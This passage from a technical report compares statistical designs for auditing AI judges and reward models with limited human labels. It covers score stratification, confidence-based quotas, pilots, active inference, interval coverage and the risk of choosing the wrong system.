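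The correction did help when there were no score strata. On the preference data, three methods that recalibrate the scores before correcting the estimate lowered the error by 3.5% to 38% without strata, but changed it by between −2% and +3% with five strata per group. For a judge that answers only yes or no, PPI++ and stratification give the same precision, as shown earlier. These results suggest that correction and stratification overlap almost as much for graded scores, so using both would save less than the sum of their separate savings.

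### Unequal quotas help when confidence is right

Confidence-based quotas had much larger effects in both directions. The extreme cases are the two systems described in the section on stratified sampling. The error fell by 49.5% in RTR-2, where the scores correctly implied low variance in the five lowest strata, on which the reference design had spent half of its 250 labels. The error rose by 71.7% in Post + reranking, where the scores implied equally low variance in the top stratum but the verdicts there varied. The confident strata of the two systems look much alike before any human labels are collected.

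Liu and colleagues also calculated the best possible quotas from the full set of labels. Compared with proportional quotas, these would have lowered the error by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, but by 8% to 11% on HelpSteer3 and 8% to 69% for the question-answering systems. In the medical example, the possible reduction is 14%. Unequal quotas therefore help most when a judge can identify large groups of items whose outcomes hardly vary. An overconfident judge also does the most damage in this situation.

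### What a pilot added

Liu and colleagues then spent about a fifth of the budget on a pilot and used its results to set the remaining quotas. Whether this design was better than the reference depended on how the estimate used the pilot labels. With the unbiased methods described earlier, it was better for none of the 19 systems when the pilot outcomes were counted separately, and for one when the weights were fixed. Simply pooling all the labels made it better for 14 systems but introduced a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points.

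Pooling worked even better when the remaining quotas came from the scores alone. This design had a lower error than the reference for 17 of the 19 systems, and than the pilot-based quotas for all 19. It doesn't need a pilot, because the auditor can calculate every quota in advance. In effect, it allocates a fifth of the labels proportionally and the rest by confidence. The proportional part limits the damage from overconfidence, so the error for Post + reranking increased by 25% instead of 71.7%. On the preference data, the design helped only on HelpSteer3.

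When Liu and colleagues averaged the quotas learned from the pilot with the score-based ones, the error was lower than with score-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19 systems, by 7% in the median case. Averaging helped for only one of the eight preference combinations.

The intervals were less reliable than the estimates. With learned quotas and pooled labels, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Averaging the quotas raised this to 88% to 94%. Fixed weights remove the bias from pooling, but coverage with them was still only 85% to 93%. The estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, so most intervals were too narrow and a few were very wide. When Liu and colleagues substituted the true variance, coverage rose to about 95%.

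### Active selection against two baselines

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that includes active inference and a stratified sampler. Liu and colleagues used its version of active inference, which stops when it reaches the label limit. That version had a lower error than the reference for seven of the 19 systems, and the robust version from Li and colleagues did for four.

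Yet robust active inference had a lower error than its own control for 18 of the 19 systems. The control used the same pilot and estimator but chose the remaining items uniformly at random. Dividing one set of error ratios by the other shows the control's error was 12% to 32% higher than the reference design's. Active selection removed up to 28% of the control's error, but this was usually not enough to match the error of simple stratification.

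Part of the control's disadvantage came from the pilot. The pilot's 32 labels corrected the predictions for those 32 items but added nothing to the estimate for the other 968. That alone raises the error by about 11%, according to the formula Liu and colleagues derive for this kind of estimate. The robust method controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the limit of 250 in about 48% of runs. Adjusting for the number of labels each method used did not change the counts of seven and four.

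Active inference beat the reference on seven systems, and confidence-based quotas gained even more on six of them. This makes sense because both methods use the same confidence scores. Liu and colleagues also tried active selection within the strata, using the sequential weights of Farquhar and colleagues. With proportional quotas, this changed the error by −5% to +16% relative to a random draw within each stratum, so it did not consistently help.

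### Why the published savings are larger

Zrnic and Candès reported that active inference needed over 70% fewer labels than classical sampling and 20% to over 60% fewer than PPI with uniform sampling. Neither baseline stratified the sample by score, although Zrnic and Candès describe active inference as a way of stratifying the population by a model's certainty. Li and colleagues likewise compared their robust method only with uniform and ordinary active sampling. The results of Liu and colleagues are compatible with both papers because Liu and colleagues made a different comparison.

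The medical example shows the same pattern. Suppose the auditor uses the judge's raw verdicts as predictions at full weight:

| Design with 200 expert labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with raw verdicts | 196 |
| Active selection with raw verdicts | 260 |
| Proportional strata, no correction | 291 |

Active selection gives 25% lower variance than its own control but 12% higher variance than two proportional strata. With better predictions, active selection outperforms proportional strata, but the size of its advantage still depends on the baseline. With the four calibrated probability levels used earlier, it needs 62% fewer labels than a simple random sample but only 32% fewer than proportional strata.

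*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method from Candès's group that chooses each item from the whole unlabelled pool and can update the predictions after every label. Its results were mixed even against simple baselines. Excluding a fraud dataset on which its intervals failed, it was more precise than uniform sampling on five of seven datasets and more precise than PPI on four.

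The uniform baseline was also weaker than a simple random sample. Its number of labels varies by chance, but its estimate divides by the planned number, which is the weakness of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate described earlier. If the true share is 50%, the baseline's variance is twice that of a simple random sample, so a method that appears to double the effective sample size may be no better than simple random sampling. At an error rate of 15%, the baseline's variance is 18% higher than that of a simple random sample.

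Wu and colleagues traced most of the method's losses against PPI to the updates. On three datasets, the first update tended to make the predictions worse, and the method did worse than PPI. When it kept the original predictions, it did better than PPI on all three. On the three datasets where the first update improved the predictions, the method did better than PPI with updates and worse without them. An auditor with 200 labels has little evidence for deciding whether to update the predictions.

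*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error of a fixed model on a fixed pool, which is closer to a reward-model audit. The method combines the sequential weights of Farquhar and colleagues with a correction from cheap predictions, and selects items whose error the predictions explain poorly. The paper reports more accurate estimates than existing methods on image classification and tabular regression. Liu and colleagues tested active selection within strata using a similar estimator without a tuned weight, and found no consistent gain.

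### Better estimates, worse choices

An audit may also be used to choose among several systems, and estimating most of them with lower error does not guarantee a better choice. Confidence-based quotas lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but they led to the wrong choice more often than proportional quotas did. With 250 labels per system, they led to the wrong choice in 2.8% of simulated audits, compared with 0.9% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, the rates were 14.2% and 10.1%.

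Confidence-based quotas harmed the estimates for systems with overconfident scores, and the best system was one of them. It had 71.4% of its answers supported, and the runner-up had 65.5%. The quotas raised the error of the best system's estimate by 51%, so that estimate fell below a rival's more often. A company choosing among reward models could have the same problem if the judge is most overconfident about the best one.

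The best design also depends on what the company needs from the ranking. Score-based quotas with a proportional fifth put fewer pairs of systems in the wrong order than the reference (6.4% versus 6.7%), but they identified the best system slightly less often (98.7%).

### How far the results apply to reward models

None of the four datasets measures reward-model error, but the formulas used for the preference data also apply to it. If the designated answer in each pair is the one the reward model ranked lower, the average preference for that answer is the error rate, with ties counted as half an error. The size of each gain depends on how well the scores separate errors from correct choices, and these datasets can't show how well they would do so for a medical reward model.

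The human labels were also less noisy than single expert verdicts. AlpacaFarm's labels average about four votes, the question-answering labels are the majority vote of five raters, and HelpSteer3's publishers had removed items with high disagreement. With only one doctor's verdict per pair, all the gains from using scores would probably be smaller, including the gain from stratification.

Sampling a quarter of the pool makes the percentage differences in variance between quotas larger than they would be in the medical example, where the experts label only 2%. The finite-pool correction subtracts the same amount from the variance under every set of quotas, so a given difference is a larger share of the remaining variance. With the same 250 labels and quotas but a much larger pool, the changes of −49.5% and +71.7% would be about −37% and +54%.

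The effect of the budget is less clear for active selection. When experts label a quarter of the pool, no item can have more than four times the average chance of selection, because a probability can't exceed 1. When they label 2%, the limit is 50 times. Active selection could therefore focus more on uncertain items in a typical expert audit, but its rare large weights would also do more harm.

Liu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with labels for only 5% of each pool, or 32 to 143 labels for the preference targets and 50 for each question-answering system. Ten score strata still lowered the mean squared error by 6% to 36% on the preference data and by 32% to 66% for the question-answering systems. Two strata per group achieved 56% to 90% of the reduction on the preference data, which is encouraging for an auditor whose judge gives only yes or no.

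Corrections did worse at this budget. Adding one fitted coefficient per group to confidence-based quotas raised the error by 3% to 9% for all eight preference combinations. With proportional quotas, fitting a separate coefficient in each of the ten strata raised it by 30% to 106%. Confidence-based quotas alone had milder effects than before, partly because every stratum had to keep at least two labels. They lowered the error for 14 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from −29% to +28%.

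These smaller tests did not include active inference. The evidence that active inference rarely improves on score strata therefore comes from budgets of a quarter of the pool, although an expert audit can obtain only about 162 or 250 labels.

Wu and colleagues did test active methods at small budgets, and their results suggest that these methods are risky for auditing rare errors. In their dataset, 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels (2.5% of the pool), the nominal 95% intervals of three active methods covered the true share of frauds only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling and PPI. The predictor gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so active selection was unlikely to choose them. Samples that missed them produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. A medical judge that overlooks dangerous drug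 interactions would cause the same failure, and an auditor with 200 labels would be even less likely to notice it.
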